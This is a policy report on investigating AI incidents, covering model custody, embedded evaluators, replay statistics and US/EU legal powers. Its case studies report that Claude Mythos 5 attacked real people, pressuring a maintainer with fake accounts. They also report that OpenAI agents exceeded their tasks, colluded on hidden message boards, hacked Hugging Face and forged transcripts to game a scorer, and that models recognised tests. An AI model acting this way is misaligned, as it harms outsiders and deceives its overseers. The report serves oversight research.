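On the day of the search, prosecutors summoned the people they most wanted to question, Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Both were abroad, and neither came. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US Justice Department had refused to help, accusing France in a letter of using a criminal case to regulate an American company's business.

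Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, compared the case with that of Pavel Durov, a French citizen who founded the messaging app Telegram. French police arrested Durov in 2024 after he flew into Paris. Lawfare saw no real chance of the same happening to Musk, who has American citizenship and the support of the US government.

The case has moved forward anyway. On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, by warrant if they failed to appear. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), the head of the cybercrime section, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for this step against Musk in late August, in a book about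 to come out.

Neither of the prosecutor's announcements lists what the officers took. The May list of offences includes three that were not on the February list: collecting personal data unlawfully, processing it without proper security, and violating the secrecy of correspondence. The search may have found evidence of these, or prosecutors may have looked again at complaints they already had. Outsiders cannot tell whether the search produced anything about how Grok works.

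### Three places to examine a model

When a developer does hand over a model, someone has to decide where to run it. Copying a trillion-weight model of two terabytes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second takes

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}\times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}}=1{,}600\ \text{seconds}\approx 27\ \text{minutes}$$

Running it is harder, because the AI processors have to hold all the weights in memory at once to work at normal speed. If each processor has 192 gigabytes of memory, holding 2,000 gigabytes of weights takes at least eleven. The processors also need memory for the text the model is working on, and servers often hold eight processors each, so an agency would probably need sixteen. At an assumed $40,000 each, these would cost $640,000, not including the servers, electricity and staff. Renting them at an assumed $5 an hour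 each would cost about $58,000 a month.

An agency could use only six processors if it stored each weight in one byte instead of two. But the model it tested would then differ slightly from the one under investigation, and the developer's expert would certainly point out the difference.

Officials who test a model on the developer's premises can start within days, because the model already runs there and the people who understand it work there. Nobody has to make another copy of the weights. But the developer controls every machine. The Commission can order it to switch off logging that would reveal what officials are testing, but officials have to trust that it has done so. They also have to trust that they have been given the right model, unless they can check its hash.

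**A secure room or sealed computing environment.** The computers in a secure room have no outside connection. Visitors leave their phones at the door and take out only results that both sides have approved. American courts often use a similar arrangement in patent disputes, where the opposing side's expert reads source code on a stand-alone computer.

A sealed environment does the same job with hardware. Its processors encrypt their memory so that even the machine's owner cannot easily read it. The developer sends in the weights and the regulator sends in its questions, both encrypted so that neither side sees what the other sent. The processor signs a statement of which software it is running, and only the agreed results come out.

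OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has piloted this method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used a small public model in place of a commercial one, so it showed that the method can work, but not that it works at the size of a leading model. The method suits a fixed list of tests better than an open-ended search, because both sides have to approve the software in advance. Researchers with physical access to such processors have also broken their protection.

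Testing a model on the regulator's own hardware gives officials full control of the tests and lets them change their plans without asking permission. The first case will be slow, because leading developers often run their models on their own software. The agency will need that software and someone who can make it work on different machines. Holding the weights also makes the agency a target for thieves.

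The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Place | Independence | Speed | Theft risk | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Low | Days | Low, with no new copy | Mostly staff and travel |
| Secure room or sealed environment | Fairly high, if the regulator checks the software and the model version | Weeks at first, days once it exists | Moderate, with one extra copy in a guarded place | Moderate, and several agencies could share it |
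| Regulator's own hardware | High | Months at first, then days | High, unless the agency's security matches the developer's | High |

The secure room is probably the best default for an agency with a few cases a year. If a fault is putting people at risk now, officials should start testing at the developer's premises, even though testing there is less independent, and then repeat the important tests elsewhere. An agency that suspects the company of falsifying results has the strongest reason to use its own machines.

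### Keeping the weights from thieves

A company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. Whoever has them can run the model without supervision and train it to stop refusing requests. If a leading model's weights were stolen from a regulator, the harm would go well beyond the developer, and legislators would probably never trust the agency with another model.

The best-known guidance is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It describes 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Its advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and planning for disloyal insiders.

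An agency that keeps its own copy goes against the first two pieces of that advice. Its security should at least match the developer's, because a thief will choose the easier target. The agency can delete the copy when the case ends and keep only the hash, provided the developer is still under an order to preserve the original.

Limiting how fast data can leave the room is a cheap and effective protection. If the outgoing line carries only 10 megabits per second, the copy takes 18 and a half days instead of 27 minutes, which gives someone time to notice. The limit would hardly slow an honest investigator, because a 1,000-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so 30,000 such answers could leave in under two and a half minutes.

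Saved activations can take up far more space than the model itself. Suppose a two-terabyte model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word fragment. Saving the activations for 30,000 answers of 1,000 fragments each would take 60 terabytes, thirty times the size of the model. Investigators who study a model's internal activity should therefore do the analysis inside the secure room and take out only the results.

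Even an API carries some risk. As Goyal and colleagues point out, people have used APIs to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data and train a rival model on its answers. A regulator that demands API access with very high usage limits should guard its login details accordingly.

Before the European Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must assess whether the expert has adequate information security or can use someone else's. The expert must maintain this security throughout, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information. But the implementing regulation sets no minimum standard, so a consultant with encrypted laptops and a laboratory with a guarded vault could both cite "security protocols". The Commission could set standards in its calls for experts by asking for modest security for work through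 an API and security close to the developer's own for work on weights.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Inspectors and outside experts arrive after something has gone wrong. Evaluators could instead be based permanently at the company, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September 2026 in an essay that also called for slower AI development. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would give outsiders lasting access to its safety practices. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

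According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" by 15 October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. This goes further than METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, when Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face.

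OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Companies can easily scale back such promises because no regulator can enforce them.

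Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments might soon find it hard to check safety claims without deeper access to models. In September, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for embedding evaluators because outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and nobody can learn about those procedures by examining the model.

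Apollo Research has a stake in the idea, since it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument about timing is sound. An evaluator who was in the building in June might remember a warning that the company's July documents leave out, and would know what the staff call their internal tools.

The main objection to embedding staff in a company is that they grow close to it. They eat lunch with the engineers, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day. Bank supervision offers some evidence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its work before the financial crisis. He reported that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, and one person he interviewed had seen this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job. Those supervisors had a public employer, whereas an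 embedded evaluator's organisation may lose its access if it writes a harsh report.

Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has also proposed rules requiring companies to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. Evaluators have less reason to please a company that did not choose them. Rotating evaluators regularly would also help, although each new one would have to learn the company's systems.

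Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organizing embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove, and publishing the results. This leaves less room for friendly relations with staff to influence the findings. If a developer claims that its monitors cover all internal use of its models, one unmonitored server is enough to disprove the claim. But evaluators can only test the claims that someone has chosen, and they need the time and access to look for such a server.

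Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A regulator can use both, and let outside auditors repeat some of the embedded team's tests. But neither group can compel a company to answer, and a company that can withdraw access will always have some influence over the evaluators inside it. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a dangerous system. That right would answer the objection better than any rule about shareholdings, because access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

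Embedding evaluators also complicates later investigations. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that had just spent a year inside Anthropic would not be automatically excluded, but its independence could be challenged, and few other organisations have comparable experience. The Commission could still ask the evaluator to volunteer what it saw. A law that voids gagging terms for a company's staff should also void them for embedded evaluators.

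## Testing the model and reconstructing an incident

Investigators with the records and a copy of the model can start working out what caused an incident. They build a timeline, list the possible explanations, rerun the model with one detail changed, and compare how often it misbehaves with and without the change.

The right remedy for an incident depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds deletions until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

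### From a timeline to rival explanations

A timeline combines records from different sources, whose clocks may differ. Suppose a hospital's log shows an agent breaking in at 03:10, and the developer's first alert came at 03:12. If the hospital's clock was four minutes slow, the break-in happened at 03:14, and the developer had two minutes' warning. Investigators can align the timestamps by finding an event that both sources recorded, such as a connection between them.

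They also need to know whether the incident was the only one. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. A regulator should therefore ask how a company searched as well as what it found.

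Next, investigators list explanations that predict different results. For the agent that broke into the hospital, the list might look like this:

| Possible explanation | What a replay should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The agent mistook the hospital for part of the test | It attacks less often when told that the hospital is real |
| Its instructions were too vague | It attacks less often when the instructions name the permitted targets |
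| A document it read contained a hidden instruction | It stops attacking when investigators remove the document |
| It tends to continue with a plan once it has started | It attacks less often when the replay begins before it made the plan |
| A late stage of training encouraged the attack | Versions saved before that stage attack less often |

More than one explanation may be right. An agent with vague instructions might also have mistaken the hospital for a simulation.

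A regulator needs more than a model's own account to reconstruct an incident. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said. In one experiment, its researchers showed each piece of evidence from one incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.

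### Replaying the decision

To replay an incident, investigators restore the transcript to a point shortly before the harmful action and let the model continue. They do this many times without changing anything to find out how often the model misbehaves from that point. Then they change one detail, such as a sentence in the instructions, and repeat the replay the same number of times. Another program imitates the websites and tools the model uses, so the model cannot attack anyone.

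The unchanged runs are necessary because the original incident was only one of many possible outcomes. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When researchers replayed the situation, it usually continued. The original transcript alone would therefore be poor evidence for a company's claim that its model reliably stops in such cases.

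The result also depends on where the replay starts. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A regulator that tested only the first case could wrongly conclude that a reminder solves the problem.

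Replays don't reproduce an incident exactly, because the imitation tools may respond differently from the real ones and earlier misbehaviour in the transcript may encourage the model to misbehave again. Investigators often use a second model to classify thousands of results, and that model makes mistakes. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between two sets of replays than in the exact rate in either. If the second model counts too many actions as attacks, it will probably do so in both sets.

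### How many runs are enough

If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it behaves well in all of $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without a bad outcome, investigators can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad outcomes is below about 3%. If customers use the model a million times a day, a 3% rate would still mean 30,000 bad outcomes a day.

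The same formula shows how hard it is to find a rare fault. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, 10,000 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs. That many runs is manageable for short answers, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 30,000 runs would take 300,000 hours, or twelve and a half days with a thousand copies of the model running at once. Replaying only the last few steps before the harmful action takes much less computing time.

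Comparing two rates also takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of unchanged replays, and investigators want to know whether a clearer instruction lowers this to 20%. The number of replays needed in each condition is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For 30% and 20%, the answer is about 293 replays in each condition, or 586 in all.

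| Attack rate without the change | Attack rate with the change | Replays needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 10% | 62 |
| 30% | 20% | 293 |
| 30% | 25% | about 1,250 |

With only 30 replays in each condition, investigators might see nine attacks without the clearer instruction and six with it. The instruction could then have lowered the true attack rate by as much as 32 percentage points or raised it by as much as 12. A company could use that result to argue that its instructions made no difference, and a regulator could use it to argue that they did.

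These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but replays from the same point in a transcript tend to resemble one another. Suppose investigators run 300 replays, 30 from each of ten starting points, and the correlation between replays from the same point is 0.2. The 300 replays then give about as much information as $300/(1+29\times0.2)\approx 44$ independent ones. Adding starting points would help more than adding replays from the same ten.

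Investigators who try many changes will eventually find one that seems to matter. If they test 20 irrelevant details separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look important. Before they start, they should write down which details they will change and which results would count as evidence. They should also repeat any surprising result with new runs.

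### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used replay to investigate an incident in one of its own tests. In the July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

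Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

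The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In each replay, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the internet. They tested nine numbers of added statements and ran 25 replays with each.

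Even with all 16 statements, the model continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 replays. By the rule of three, the true rate was probably at least 88%. If the model had attacked because of an honest mistake, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model directly, about four statements were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

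Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 replays. That drop is far too large to be chance, so 25 replays were enough to show that the ban had an effect, but the true attack rate under the ban could still be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it continue with its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave many bad arguments for a simulation and no clearly bad ones for a real person. In 12% of its answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the date was correct. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training records to check.

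Another possible reason the statements had no effect is that the replays began when the model was already about to submit the malicious code. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that a model may persist with a plan it has started. The replays are therefore good evidence that correcting the mistake did not stop an attack in progress, but weaker evidence about whether a model that knew the truth from the beginning would have planned one.

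The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled safeguards. Those choices made the attacks possible, but the choice of model mattered too. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in 500 runs, which puts its rate in scenarios like these below about 0.6%, though that limit would be somewhat higher if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results.

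AISI was investigating itself, and its study focuses on the model rather than the decision to allow internet access. It has covered its own security in other publications and is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. A regulator in the same position should also have outsiders examine how it set up the test.

### When a model recognises a test

Regulators have already dealt with products that behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment that measured their exhaust. One emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times, although both types of car had passed the official laboratory tests.

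For about a year after the results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it recalled cars for a repair that did little to help. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after US regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Its software had recognised the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and had switched on the full emission controls only during the test, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the deception.

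Järviniemi and colleagues found that several newer models often recognised the researchers' scenarios as behavioural tests, so lower attack rates might reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour.

Investigators can check a model's test results by comparing them with its behaviour in real use. Suppose a customer-service agent gives improper refunds in 1 of 1,000 tests, but the company's logs show 12 in 1,000 similar conversations with real customers. Investigators should then use the logs to estimate the rate of improper refunds and find out why the tests understated it. If they have no suitable logs, they can make the tests more realistic in stages and see whether the rate rises.

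Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A gap between test results and real behaviour therefore does not prove that the developer cheated.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

AISI could replay its incident because it could still run the model, but the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not replay theirs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

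OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to attack a piece of practice software through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages through a shared internal service.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
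|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the internal service |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI investigates and replaces the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart and begins launching tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet |
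| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to get the answers to their tasks improperly, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

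More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the others cheat.

The same concern about the scorer explains the forged transcripts, at least 96 of which contained actions that did not match what the agent had done. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, and in the reasoning they read, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people.

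#### How they checked the evidence

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for the third visit. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The new material corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had thought that a term that often appeared in the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, one of the main organisers of the effort to cheat.

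To check whether important transcripts were still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, although many individual transcripts had gaps. Any regulator that receives a selection of records from a company could use this check.

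The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. A regulator in this position should use at least two models that were not involved in the incident, each from a different developer, and have people check a random sample of the models' conclusions.

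#### What the terms left out

Before the work began, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered:

1. which models took part
2. what instructions the agents had
3. what they did, and in what order
4. how they reasoned
5. whether they tried to hide their actions
6. whether they worked together
7. whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

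About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a highly persistent internal model. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not run the model to test whether changing a detail would change the behaviour. Their account of the causes therefore rests on the agents' reasoning and the order of events.

For example, the report suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. Investigators with access to the model could have tested this by giving it 293 impossible tasks and 293 similar but solvable ones, and comparing how often it looked for ways to cheat on each set. They could also have tested a possibility that an OpenAI researcher raised, that training the agents to collaborate had made them more willing to follow one another's requests.

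The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI used its right to redact the published version to limit these to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

Critics blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. They argued that the company had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation. One wanted a neutral body to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

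Wijk and colleagues see the arrangement more favourably. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in early, answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a regulator should be able to write its findings without worrying about whether it will be invited back.

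Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report mostly left the important questions unanswered and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. METR's agreement did not cover those subjects either, so nobody independent examined them.

Other voluntary arrangements have varied widely. For its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, METR has an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could tell readers about the redactions.

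### Which powers would have made a difference

According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators should also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Several legal powers would have let METR, or a regulator in its place, answer more of these questions about the break-in.

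| What METR could not establish | What stood in the way | Power that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Whether impossible tasks or some other detail caused the attack | It could not run the main model | An order to keep the model and let investigators replay the incident |
| Whether training encouraged the behaviour | The agreement excluded the subject | A demand for the reward design, training records and saved versions |
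| Why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July | The agreement excluded safeguards and OpenAI's investigation | A demand for internal messages, and compulsory interviews with whoever approved the restart |
| How the earlier and later incidents were connected to this one | OpenAI set the dates | A demand for records covering dates that the regulator chooses |
| Whether other organisations' records supported OpenAI's data | OpenAI supplied the main sources | A demand to Hugging Face and other companies for their logs |

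The power to replay the incident would have added most to METR's account of the cause, but only if the model still existed. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either, which leaves this unclear. A regulator could have ordered OpenAI to restore access if the company had only restricted it, but if OpenAI had deleted the model, only an earlier preservation order would have helped.

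Documents and testimony about the restart would probably matter more for deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI knew by 7 July that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service, and it replaced the service before resuming the tests. An investigator would want to know whether anyone had warned that replacing the service was not enough, and what the person who approved the restart had read.

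A power to make the company generate information would also have helped establish the timeline. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. A regulator could have given OpenAI two months to reconstruct the times and explain its method.

No regulator clearly has all of these powers for such a case. The AI Office cannot compel testimony and has no power over outsiders such as Hugging Face. The FTC has no express power to order a replay, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can order tests only for its work on digital markets.

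## Legal limits on the powers

A legislature could fill these gaps, but a company could still challenge the new powers in court. American and European judges worked out the limits on investigators in cases about paper records, business premises and human witnesses. They have rarely had to apply those limits to a trained model.

### Demands for information in the United States

An American agency's demand for information has to pass a fairly easy test, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier decree. The Court held that such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence that the company broke the law. A company that finds a demand excessive should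 first try to negotiate with the agency.

If the FTC suspected that a developer had overstated the safety of its agent, the developer's logs and test results would clearly be relevant. A court would probably accept that the weights are relevant too, because whether the marketing was true depends on how the model behaves, though the developer might object that the agency can judge the marketing without them. A demand for the weights of one named version is also legally safer than a vague demand for "all materials", even though the weights are far more valuable.

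The test doesn't settle whether the FTC can make a company run a model. The salt producers had to write new reports, so an agency can make a company create some information. But no court appears to have decided whether the power to demand a report covers 20,000 model answers to questions that officials chose.

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that forcing a cloud company to open a customer's data may be an unconstitutional search of the customer, particularly if the customer encrypted the data. Lu thinks the law protects usage figures, such as the amount of computing power and the length of a training run, much less than the data itself. A regulator could therefore ask the cloud company when a model was running, but it should ask the developer for the weights.

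### Inspections and closely regulated industries

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a business owner could refuse to let a federal safety inspector in without a warrant. A warrant for this kind of inspection is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the agency can rely on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect. An AI regulator, for example, might plan to visit every developer above a certain size once a year.

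The warrant rule suits entry to offices and data centres. When an agency orders a developer to send it a model, officials don't enter any premises, so the easier test for information demands probably applies. A permanent connection to the developer's internal systems would be closer to a search, because officials could look around freely. No court appears to have ruled on such a connection.

Inspectors can enter some "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit the time, place and scope of those inspections.

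The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because they pose no comparable risk to public welfare and because most of the rules they follow apply to many businesses. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the 5–4 decision as restricting the older doctrine.

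Lower courts haven't treated the list of closely regulated industries as closed, though. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless searches of a massage business. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit told the district court to decide whether a Kansas kennel owner's business was closely regulated.

AI development has a stronger case than hotels for being treated as a closely regulated industry, because it poses greater risks. Developers warn of catastrophes, and their agents have broken into other organisations' computers. But few regulations are specific to the industry. Developers don't need a licence, and California's SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. A court might also worry that almost any business that trains a model would lose its protection against warrantless inspections. A law that licensed only the few developers of the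 most capable models would largely address both concerns.

Even then, the government would have to show that searching without a warrant is necessary. An administrator can delete a file in seconds, which is a reason to search without notice. But if a preservation order is already in force, the company must keep the evidence while a judge reviews the agency's demand. If the agency fears the company will ignore the order, it can seek a warrant without telling the company. A law that provides for both preservation orders and warrants without notice probably doesn't need the exception to the warrant requirement.

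### Limits in the European Union

European investigators must show that their measures are proportionate. A national judge asked to authorise an inspection under Article 75a of the EU AI Act checks proportionality, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide whether the AI Office's decision was lawful. A company that considers an inspection illegal therefore usually has to sue while it goes ahead or afterwards.

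Competition cases suggest how the court might treat large collections of data. In *Nexans* (2020), it accepted that inspectors could copy data at a company's site and finish examining the copy in Brussels. That would help the AI Office, whose officials would struggle to examine two terabytes of weights during a short site visit.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In EU competition cases, it covers communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, but not with a company's own legal department. No court appears to have decided whether the same rule applies under the AI Act. If it does, officials could read an in-house lawyer's memo about a break-in, even though American law would usually protect that memo.

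A developer might also have its lawyers commission a safety test and then claim that the results are privileged. An American court rejected a similar claim in 2020, when it ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the bank would have needed a similar one for its business anyway. Even if a developer's claim succeeds, a regulator with access to the model can run the test again, because privilege covers the lawyers' report and not the model's behavior.

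### Is a forced test a kind of testimony?

When a regulator orders a company to run its model, the regulator obtains text that did not exist before, some of which may read like a confession. The company might argue that the order forces it to testify against itself.

In the United States, a company can't invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have it. An engineer can refuse to answer incriminating questions, but can't use that right to withhold records held on the company's behalf. The same rule would probably apply to an order to operate the company's model.

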